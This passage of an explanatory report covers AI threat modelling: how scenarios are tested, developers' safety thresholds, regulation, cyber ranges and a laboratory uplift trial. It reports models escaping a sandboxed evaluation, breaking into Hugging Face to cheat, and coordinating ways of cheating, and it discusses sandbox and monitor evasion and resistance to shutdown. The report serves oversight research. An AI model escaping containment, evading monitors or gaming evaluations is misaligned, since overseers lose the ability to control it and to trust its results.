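To test this scenario, researchers could put the agent in a simulated office, block every honest way of meeting the target, and make it easy to forge an approval instead. They could then vary the pressure in its instructions and the permissions it has. If the agent never forged anything across a wide range of these conditions, that would count against the scenario, provided the researchers had also shown it could write a convincing forgery when told to. Without that check, they might mistake inability for good behaviour. They would still need to treat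 a good result with some caution, because models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes.

The baseline is also harder to define. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense, since the risk doesn't exist without the AI system. An analyst can still run the agent with and without permission to send mail unsupervised, which would show how much of the risk comes from that permission. Comparing the agent with a human debt collector under the same pressure would show whether it behaves worse than the person it replaced.

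An incident in July 2026 shows that such a chain can occur outside a constructed scenario. According to CSIS, which cites OpenAI's preliminary account, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained further privileges, moved between systems and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The models had the capability, a gap in the isolation gave them the opportunity, and a tendency to pursue a good result by forbidden means took the place of a criminal motive.

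According to one timeline that CSIS cites, in the weeks before the attack, models in training had received accidentally impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. After this caused an outage, OpenAI discovered it, fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. The fixes had removed one opportunity to coordinate but not the propensity to do so. An analyst with a written scenario of this kind might have treated the recreated channel as an indicator that the agents would behave the same way at the next opportunity.

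Broader scenarios about loss of control need the same work before anyone can test them. Touzet and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram around the event "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". The causes include deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, and rapid self-improvement. The barriers include limits on computing power before the event and an internationally coordinated shutdown after it. The diagram is a reasonable map of the subject, but "loses effective control" is still too vague to test. A narrower scenario could specify an agent with access to a company's servers, an operator who orders it to stop, and a log that records whether it starts another copy of itself before stopping.

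## What developers' frameworks and the rules require and disclose

AI developers write scenarios of harm too, but they usually publish only the thresholds they derive from them. The thresholds appear in *frontier safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

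A framework is good evidence of which harms a developer has thought about and what it has promised. It is weaker evidence of what the developer does, since a company may do more or less than it publishes. Frameworks also go out of date quickly. Anthropic and Meta both replaced theirs in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

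### How a scenario becomes a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes four kinds of threshold that a developer could use. The Forum is an association of large AI developers. The examples below apply its four kinds to supplier fraud, with invented figures:

| Threshold | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An ability that matters in a threat scenario | The model can correspond with a bookkeeper for a week in a supplier's name without raising suspicion |
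| Risk | A likelihood or severity of harm, in numbers | Expected losses from the model exceed $1 billion a year |
| Compute | The processing power used in training | The developer trained the model with more than a set number of operations |
| Outcome | A harmful scenario, and how far the model advances it | The model substantially helps a small group to defraud 10,000 firms |

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a later report by the Forum, compares the strengths of compute, risk and capability thresholds. Compute is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more risk. Risk thresholds address risk directly but depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Capability thresholds fall between the two in how easy they are to measure and how closely they track risk, and they are the kind that developers use most often for cybersecurity.

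Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta works backwards from the harm, as in fault tree analysis. It holds workshops with internal and outside experts to identify catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could produce them, considering state and non-state attackers with high and low skill. It then identifies the capabilities that would make each scenario possible, and designs a new test for any new scenario a workshop produces. A model reaches a threshold when it would "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios. After adding safeguards, Meta returns to threat modelling to judge how much the model would still contribute.

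Meta announced the current version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new version adds loss of control to the areas of risk and changes the test for a threshold. The test in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that made an attack much easier might not have counted if a competitor's model could do the same. Such a model could count under the new wording, so the two-word change makes the threshold stricter.

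OpenAI starts from areas of capability and asks which of them deserve a threshold. A *Tracked Category*, the kind that OpenAI measures most closely, has to meet five criteria:

- *Plausible.* Someone can describe a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable.* Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm.
- *Severe.* The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
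- *Net new.* Nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or can't feasibly prevent it after a certain point.

Three categories currently meet all five: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI then writes a threat model for each and derives two thresholds from it. At the *High* threshold a model significantly increases an existing danger, and at the *Critical* threshold it creates a danger without precedent.

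The second criterion is a problem for threat modelling because it can exclude a danger that has no test. Jackson and colleagues made a similar complaint, that available data tends to determine what people measure. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by keeping a list of *Research Categories*, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its tendency to perform differently when under evaluation.

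Google DeepMind uses threat modelling to set what it calls critical capability levels. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and roadmaps for safety work. A threshold only marks the point at which a developer has promised to act. A risk report can be more informative because the developer can use it to explain how a model's abilities, the likely attackers and the safeguards relate to one another.

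### What the industry body recommends

The Forum based its 2026 report on discussions among its member firms, so it is the industry's account of itself, and it mixes description with advice. According to the Forum, every member has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but only "several firms" have made threat modelling part of how they manage that risk.

Its advice on method will be familiar to security engineers. Firms should set out the attack as a kill chain, use ATT&CK and STRIDE, and write down what an attacker needs in skills and tools. They should start from the worst outcomes, partly by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, a destructive computer worm of 2017. The Forum then wants each detailed scenario to specify five things, which for the attack on the invoice firm might be:

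- *Threat actor:* a criminal group that can adapt malicious software but not write it.
- *Exploited vulnerability:* a flaw in the bookkeeper's document reader, for which the firm has not installed the fix.
- *Attack technique:* an email with a harmful attachment.
- *Kill chain stages:* everything from delivery to copying the supplier file, with AI help mainly in writing the email and adapting the code.
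- *Estimated impact:* stolen supplier data from 400 firms, and the frauds that follow.

A firm can use such a scenario to check its safeguards, for example by testing whether its automated filters would detect someone asking a model for each of these steps. The five fields do not include a baseline or a result that would count against the scenario. But elsewhere in the report, the Forum asks firms to look for bottlenecks that AI could remove and to consider linking each threat model to particular tests.

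The Forum finds that thresholds for cyber risk are converging on two abilities: giving significant help to people with little expertise, and carrying out a whole attack without human involvement. The wording still varies a good deal. This table compares thresholds that the Forum collected in February 2026 with OpenAI's High threshold:

| Company | Attacker | Baseline | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
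| Amazon | Someone moderately skilled, with knowledge at undergraduate level | Other publicly available research or tools | Help find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic, before its revision took effect | Not stated | Not stated | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Implied, since the harm has to be additional | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
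| Meta, before its revision | Not stated | Not stated | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish |
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws |

These statements are short, and the companies may describe attackers in more detail elsewhere, as Meta does in general terms. But only Amazon's threshold describes the attacker in enough detail for an outsider to choose suitable participants for a trial. Amazon's baseline, however, rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. OpenAI avoids this for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

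The Forum acknowledges several of these weaknesses. Companies have not agreed on what "significant" help means, or on which security practices make a target well protected. Their thresholds focus on unskilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, who may gain less from AI but could do the most damage with it. The Forum also leaves open whether a small advantage to thousands of beginners should count the same as a large advantage to one group.

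### One threshold traced back to its scenario

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, called *zero-day* exploits, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's framework gives the danger behind the threshold in a few lines. Someone acting alone could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own, and cause a catastrophe. The framework adds that new methods of attack are generally the most serious because they are rare and hard to predict. The Forum's five fields help to show how much of a scenario this amounts to:

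| Field | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | "Unilateral actors", without their skills, money or aims |
| Exploited vulnerability | Unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems |
| Attack technique | New exploits, or new ways of controlling a computer after breaking in |
| Kill chain stages | The whole chain, with no stage described separately |
| Estimated impact | A catastrophe, which under OpenAI's general definition means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

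The published account is more specific about what the model can do than about what happens after it breaks in. Suppose someone uses the model to get into a power company's control system. Thousands of people would die only if the intruder could also cause a long failure, the operators could not run the plant by hand, and hospitals ran out of fuel for their generators. An analyst would want to check each of those steps, since any of them might be the bottleneck. OpenAI may have done so privately, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework.

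They can check the capability a little better, by counting the hardened systems for which a model finds working exploits, although "many" has no set number. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by holistic judgement of all the evidence, so a test score is only one input to the decision.

A threshold can force a decision even when the public cannot reconstruct the scenario behind it. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified any in the 2025 version. When it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it described stronger safeguards.

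In another pathway in the same part of the framework, the AI system itself is the source of the threat. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the sandbox (the isolated environment where developers run it) or the software that monitors it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. In July 2026, models followed the first part of this pathway when they broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had identified the danger 15 months earlier, but the environment's isolation still had a gap.

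The same AI model needs more than one threat model because its access and users change between research, internal use and release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post of 18 November 2026, separates these three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it also has to protect against misuse by large numbers of people.

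### What the rules ask for

The EU and California now have rules that refer to frameworks. The EU's voluntary code asks developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk and to build risk models from them. Signatories must give their framework to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), so the regulator can ask for more information than the public sees.

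California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the use of models inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to promise less, since a commitment to run a specific test is easier to break than a commitment to test "as appropriate".

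NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, AI 800-1, is voluntary. Its second draft, from January 2025, starts with anticipating how people might misuse a model and covers measurement later.

OpenAI, for example, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI describes it as a public summary of the fuller document required under the European code. The company writes that it develops risk scenarios and threat models and estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but the summary does not include the estimates.

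Much of the legal document's content comes from the older framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. Its top tier for cyber risk, for instance, repeats the older framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. But its definition of a serious harm is much broader, and includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the legal document's financial threshold is at least 200 times lower.

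### How the frameworks score

Stelling and Murray worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. In 2025, they and their colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They published each score with the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They also calculated a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

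| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of its peers would score 54%. Risk modelling is scored under risk identification, along with classifying known risks and looking for unknown ones. Risk identification has the lowest median of the four parts, and even the hypothetical company would get less than half of the available marks for it.

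Governance has the highest ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow arrangements such as audits from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be being developed. If they are right, better commitments alone would raise governance scores faster than threat modelling scores.

Most companies score near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified before. They tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and weapons. A team that chooses cybersecurity as a category before writing a threat model will find pathways through cybersecurity, but it has little chance of discovering that the category list was wrong. OpenAI and Meta both guard against this to some extent. OpenAI requires a plausible pathway before it tracks a category, and Meta uses its workshops to look for new outcomes.

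The similarity between the companies' lists is only weak evidence that they cover the most important dangers, because one company may have learned from another. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria. Similar lists would be stronger evidence if the teams had developed them independently.

All twelve companies also score below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but asks only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It doesn't state an acceptable probability, so nobody outside the company can work out whether a particular model is over the limit.

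Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with excellent private threat models could score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal that applies practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI worked on both papers. A developer might reasonably object that it never agreed to that standard. The scores also predate Anthropic's and Meta's current frameworks, so they are no longer a fair ranking of those two companies. The study's published reasoning is more useful than its percentages, because a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the passage and judge it again.

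### Risks that no framework adopts

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four categories, each with its own scale from low to critical. The second version dropped persuasion because, OpenAI explained, the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would address them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back much of the same subject as "harmful manipulation".

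Andrew Maynard uses this history in his 2026 preprint *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, which compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard defines an *orphan risk* as one that matters to society but falls outside a company's system for managing risk. He identifies four filters a risk must pass before a company voluntarily includes it in that system: whether it can be measured, how severe it is, whether the response can be audited, and how much addressing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors.

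Maynard uses the term *safety differential* for the gap between the risks a company selects and the risks regulators select for it. His main example is harmful manipulation. Companies describe this risk fluently where the law requires them to, but most leave it out of the frameworks they write for themselves. He finds little evidence that the risk suddenly grew between April 2025 and May 2026. The law changed in that time, and OpenAI says it wrote the new document for legal reasons, so his explanation for the category's return is convincing.

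Maynard's evidence is less direct on motives. Public documents can show that a risk disappeared from a list, but not whether competitive cost contributed to its removal. An orphan risk may also still receive some attention. Maynard accepts that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion are real, but they have no published thresholds or advance commitments, so outsiders can't easily tell when the company weakens them. He also discloses that he rewrote the paper from a draft by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares.

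A risk can return to the list without a usable threat model. OpenAI gives three tiers, with examples, for cyber risk and for loss of control. It gives none for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. That is fair for campaigns whose effects depend on who spreads a message and who believes it, but written scenarios could still help the people doing the monitoring decide what to look for.

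Supplier fraud shows how the filters can exclude ordinary harms. It is easy to measure, and criminals already commit it. But at $8,000 a payment, it would take 25 million successful frauds to reach $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Reaching the legal figure of $1 billion would take 125,000, all in a single incident. Thousands of unconnected gangs could cause losses on that scale without any one of them causing a catastrophe. Meta's earlier framework listed widespread economic damage from fraud and scams as an outcome, so a developer can include such a risk by counting the losses together.

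The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable similarly tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly, such as a loss of trust in messages from banks, because people could in principle still do something about it at each stage.

### Why developers publish so little

OpenAI defends its high bar for severity by saying that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. The argument has some force because a company has a limited number of experts, and giving every fraud the same attention as a pandemic would leave too few to work on pandemics. But this is an argument about the company's internal priorities, and it does not explain why smaller harms should have no published thresholds.

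Developers also limit what they disclose for security reasons. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property. Meta promises as much detail as possible in the reports that accompany its models, except for trade secrets and material the law allows it to withhold. It says it will explain its redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk. For nuclear weapons, the obstacle is partly legal. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

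A complete threat model would be useful to an attacker because it identifies the step where most attempts fail and the safeguard that developers rely on most. The danger is greatest for biological weapons, where a precise account of what holds beginners back could show them what they are missing.

Other parts of a threat model are much less risky to publish. A developer could disclose the attacker's assumed skill and budget, the baseline, and the test result that would change its mind, while withholding the technical steps. If a company says it tested its model with biology graduates who had three months and a search engine, an outside scientist can judge whether the test fits the threat, while an attacker learns almost nothing. The developer could show the withheld steps to a regulator or to reviewers with security clearance.

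Secrecy is harder to justify when it also protects the company from criticism. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for safety or to hide a weak analysis, and OpenAI lists intellectual property as well as safety among its reasons. Meta's promise to explain its redactions helps a little, but the public still depends on Meta's own account of what it left out.

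## Experiments: capability tests, simulated attacks and uplift trials

Once a developer has named an ability it considers dangerous, experiments can test whether a model has it. They range from exam questions that a computer can mark in minutes to trials in which volunteers work in a laboratory for weeks. The quicker ones leave out more of what a real event would involve, so their results are harder to apply to a scenario.

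### From a step to a test

Take the scenario in which a criminal group breaks into the invoice firm's network and copies the supplier file. An analyst who wants to know how much a language model would help could use any of four designs, listed here from the least to the most realistic:

| Design | Example for the break-in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers questions about flaws in document readers | Whether it can put the knowledge to use |
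| Single task | The model gets one flawed program and has to exploit it to read a hidden file | Everything before and after that step |
| Simulated network | The model starts on one computer and has to find its own way to the supplier file | The firm's staff, and often the first entry |
| Trial with people | Volunteers with the group's skills attack a copy of the network, half of them with the model | The group's motives, and its fear of arrest |

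The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers use these designs. In a *relative capability assessment*, they compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe, mostly on question sets and other standard benchmarks. If the new model does consistently worse, they can usually stop testing. This works for a small, cheap model, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to compare it with.

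A *bottleneck assessment* tests for one ability that experts think attackers need and currently lack. A *threat simulation assessment* runs a large part of the scenario from start to finish, so it depends less on whether the experts picked the right bottleneck. It also costs far more, and the Forum doubts that developers could run one for every model.

### How Google DeepMind chose what to test

Many tests of hacking ability began as puzzles for human competitions. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead developed tests from an analysis of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the uses were mundane, such as reading up on published flaws or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive.

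From these records and from reports on major breaches, they selected seven typical attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malicious software
- flooding a service with traffic until it fails
- intercepting messages between two parties
- SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into a website's input field
- cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers
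- attacks through previously unknown flaws

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues then had ten of Google's offensive security experts estimate the cost of repeating 13 historical attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry worm of 2017. For each phase of the kill chain, the experts estimated the expenses and the days of work that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

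| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The 10% cut-off is low. If an attacker spent the same amount on all seven phases, each would take 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The shares themselves are more informative. A model that made weaponisation ten times cheaper would cut the cost of an average attack by about 32%, while the same reduction for installation would cut it by about 3%.

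A step can also hold attackers back because it takes skill, not only because it costs money. The experts estimated costs for someone who could do every step. A beginner might be unable to do even a cheap one, and a model that supplied the missing skill would then matter far more than the step's share of the cost suggests.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs, each of which required at least one bottleneck skill. The challenges were *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. The model could enter up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped a command's options or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed.

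The model succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that testers had paid most attention to exploiting flaws and little to evasion, so the usual tests would have missed what this model did best. But evasion matters mainly during the installation and command-and-control phases, which together make up only about a tenth of the estimated cost.

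Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could make attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but would not give them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion applied to one model with a tight limit on its commands, and it is now out of date. The method is still useful, because anyone can rerun the tests on a new model and see which phase of an attack has become cheaper. Its last step is supposed to score how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, but the main published results are solve rates, and nobody knows how much money an attacker saves when a model solves 30% of a set of puzzles.

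### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also used capture-the-flag tasks at first. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these tasks were too simple and unrealistic for the most advanced systems, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore began to build *cyber ranges*, simulated networks of many computers, based on what its risk modelling required.

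One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from one computer to the next and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

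A model can be good at every step and still rarely finish. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the whole attack would be

*p*³².

A model that succeeded at 96% of steps would finish about 27% of the time, and one that succeeded at 98% would finish about 52% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed one. But they show how a small improvement on single tasks could nearly double the rate of complete attacks.

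Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to finish, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3. (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier put GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10.)

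Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. The 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 7% to 65% if it finishes 3 of 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% if it finishes 6. But the first complete attack is informative whatever the exact rate, because an attacker can try more than once.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed this range in April because it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment. That failure therefore did not measure the model's ability to attack industrial systems, although the final score alone could have suggested that it was bad at this.

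### What a network without defenders leaves out

AISI warns that both ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no security staff and little defensive software, and the attacker loses nothing by setting off an alert. A model that tries hundreds of passwords in a few minutes can therefore score as well as a stealthy one, although in a real company the same behaviour might lock the account and lead an analyst to investigate.

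The attacks also begin after the intruder has gained access to the network. At the invoice firm, that would be after the bookkeeper opened the harmful document. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had such access, but that it was uncertain whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI listed the same missing defences when it compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones.

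On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results for a harder range called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it represents a company that does sensitive research and has much stronger security controls, including software that detects attacks on individual computers. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route planned by its designers, so the models had to find their own.

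Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This result removes one of the doubts about the earlier tests, that models might succeed only where security was poor and someone had left a way in. Other doubts remain, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, a step the test was supposed to include.

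The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, stresses that the findings do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. These statements are compatible because AISI is describing the models' ability, which a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner might increase, while the agency is describing the chance of success against a company that fights back, which could be much lower.

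The lack of defenders in the simulation matters more for some victims than for others. A bank's security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical intrusion. The invoice firm has no security team, so leaving one out makes the simulation more realistic for that scenario. However, the firm probably keeps its files with a cloud provider, and Zero Energy has no cloud services.

### Novices in a laboratory

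A cyber range can show what a model does alone, but in many scenarios a person uses a model to help with hands-on work. An *uplift trial* measures how much the model helps by giving it to some participants and comparing them with others who do the same work without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory skills that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

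Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and the judges did not know which group had produced the results.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed it. One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

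Other measures suggested a benefit. The task with the clearest difference was growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, though chance could still explain the gap (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller stages, a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them.

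Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated benefit is modest, and the probability that there is any benefit is about six in seven. The interval is wide enough to include both no benefit and a more than doubled success rate.

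The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

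The participants may have been held back partly by gaps in the models' knowledge, partly by their own lack of skill at questioning them, and partly by the difficulty of learning a manual skill from text. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice was unlikely to notice. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one, although the work involved judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

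### Why a null result from 2025 settles little about 2026

Even for the models in the trial, the result does not rule out an effect large enough to worry about, so it does not prove that those models were safe. It would be a mistake to ask only whether newer ones are more capable.

Newer models are better at many things, and the improvement can be abrupt. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks until April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, although its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it. Someone who had tested only Sol would have had no reason to expect this. Most of the models in the laboratory trial were even older than Sol. GPT-5 became available on the 28th day of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th.

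Progress in hacking does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work. A hacking agent can make thousands of attempts quickly and at little expense, whereas a novice has to wait days to find out whether a culture has died. A model with better biological knowledge might change little if the main obstacle in 2025 was manual skill, but a more accurate model could change a great deal if the obstacle was wrong advice about materials. The trial can't show which it was, but researchers could cheaply check whether newer models still make the same errors before they pay for another eight weeks in a laboratory.

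People also get better at working with language models, and specialised biology software already makes fewer of the mistakes that frustrated these participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The study also leaves out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, since the researchers provided the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

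The models in the trial had done well on written tests of biological knowledge, and some had outscored experts, but they helped novices with laboratory work only modestly, if at all. A model's high score on a written test is therefore poor evidence that a beginner using it will succeed at the physical work.

### The case that hacking tests miss the risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco, object more generally in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that many papers present success at a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. A test identifies a hazard but only partly shows how often it might occur. The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the technique, which they are more likely to do if it saves money, works on many victims at once, needs little skill and gets past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of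 attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Phishing is their main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write good phishing emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Another organisation's count fell sharply that year, when a company that gave away free web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. Researchers may have tested the wrong skill, because some fraudsters are thought to write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

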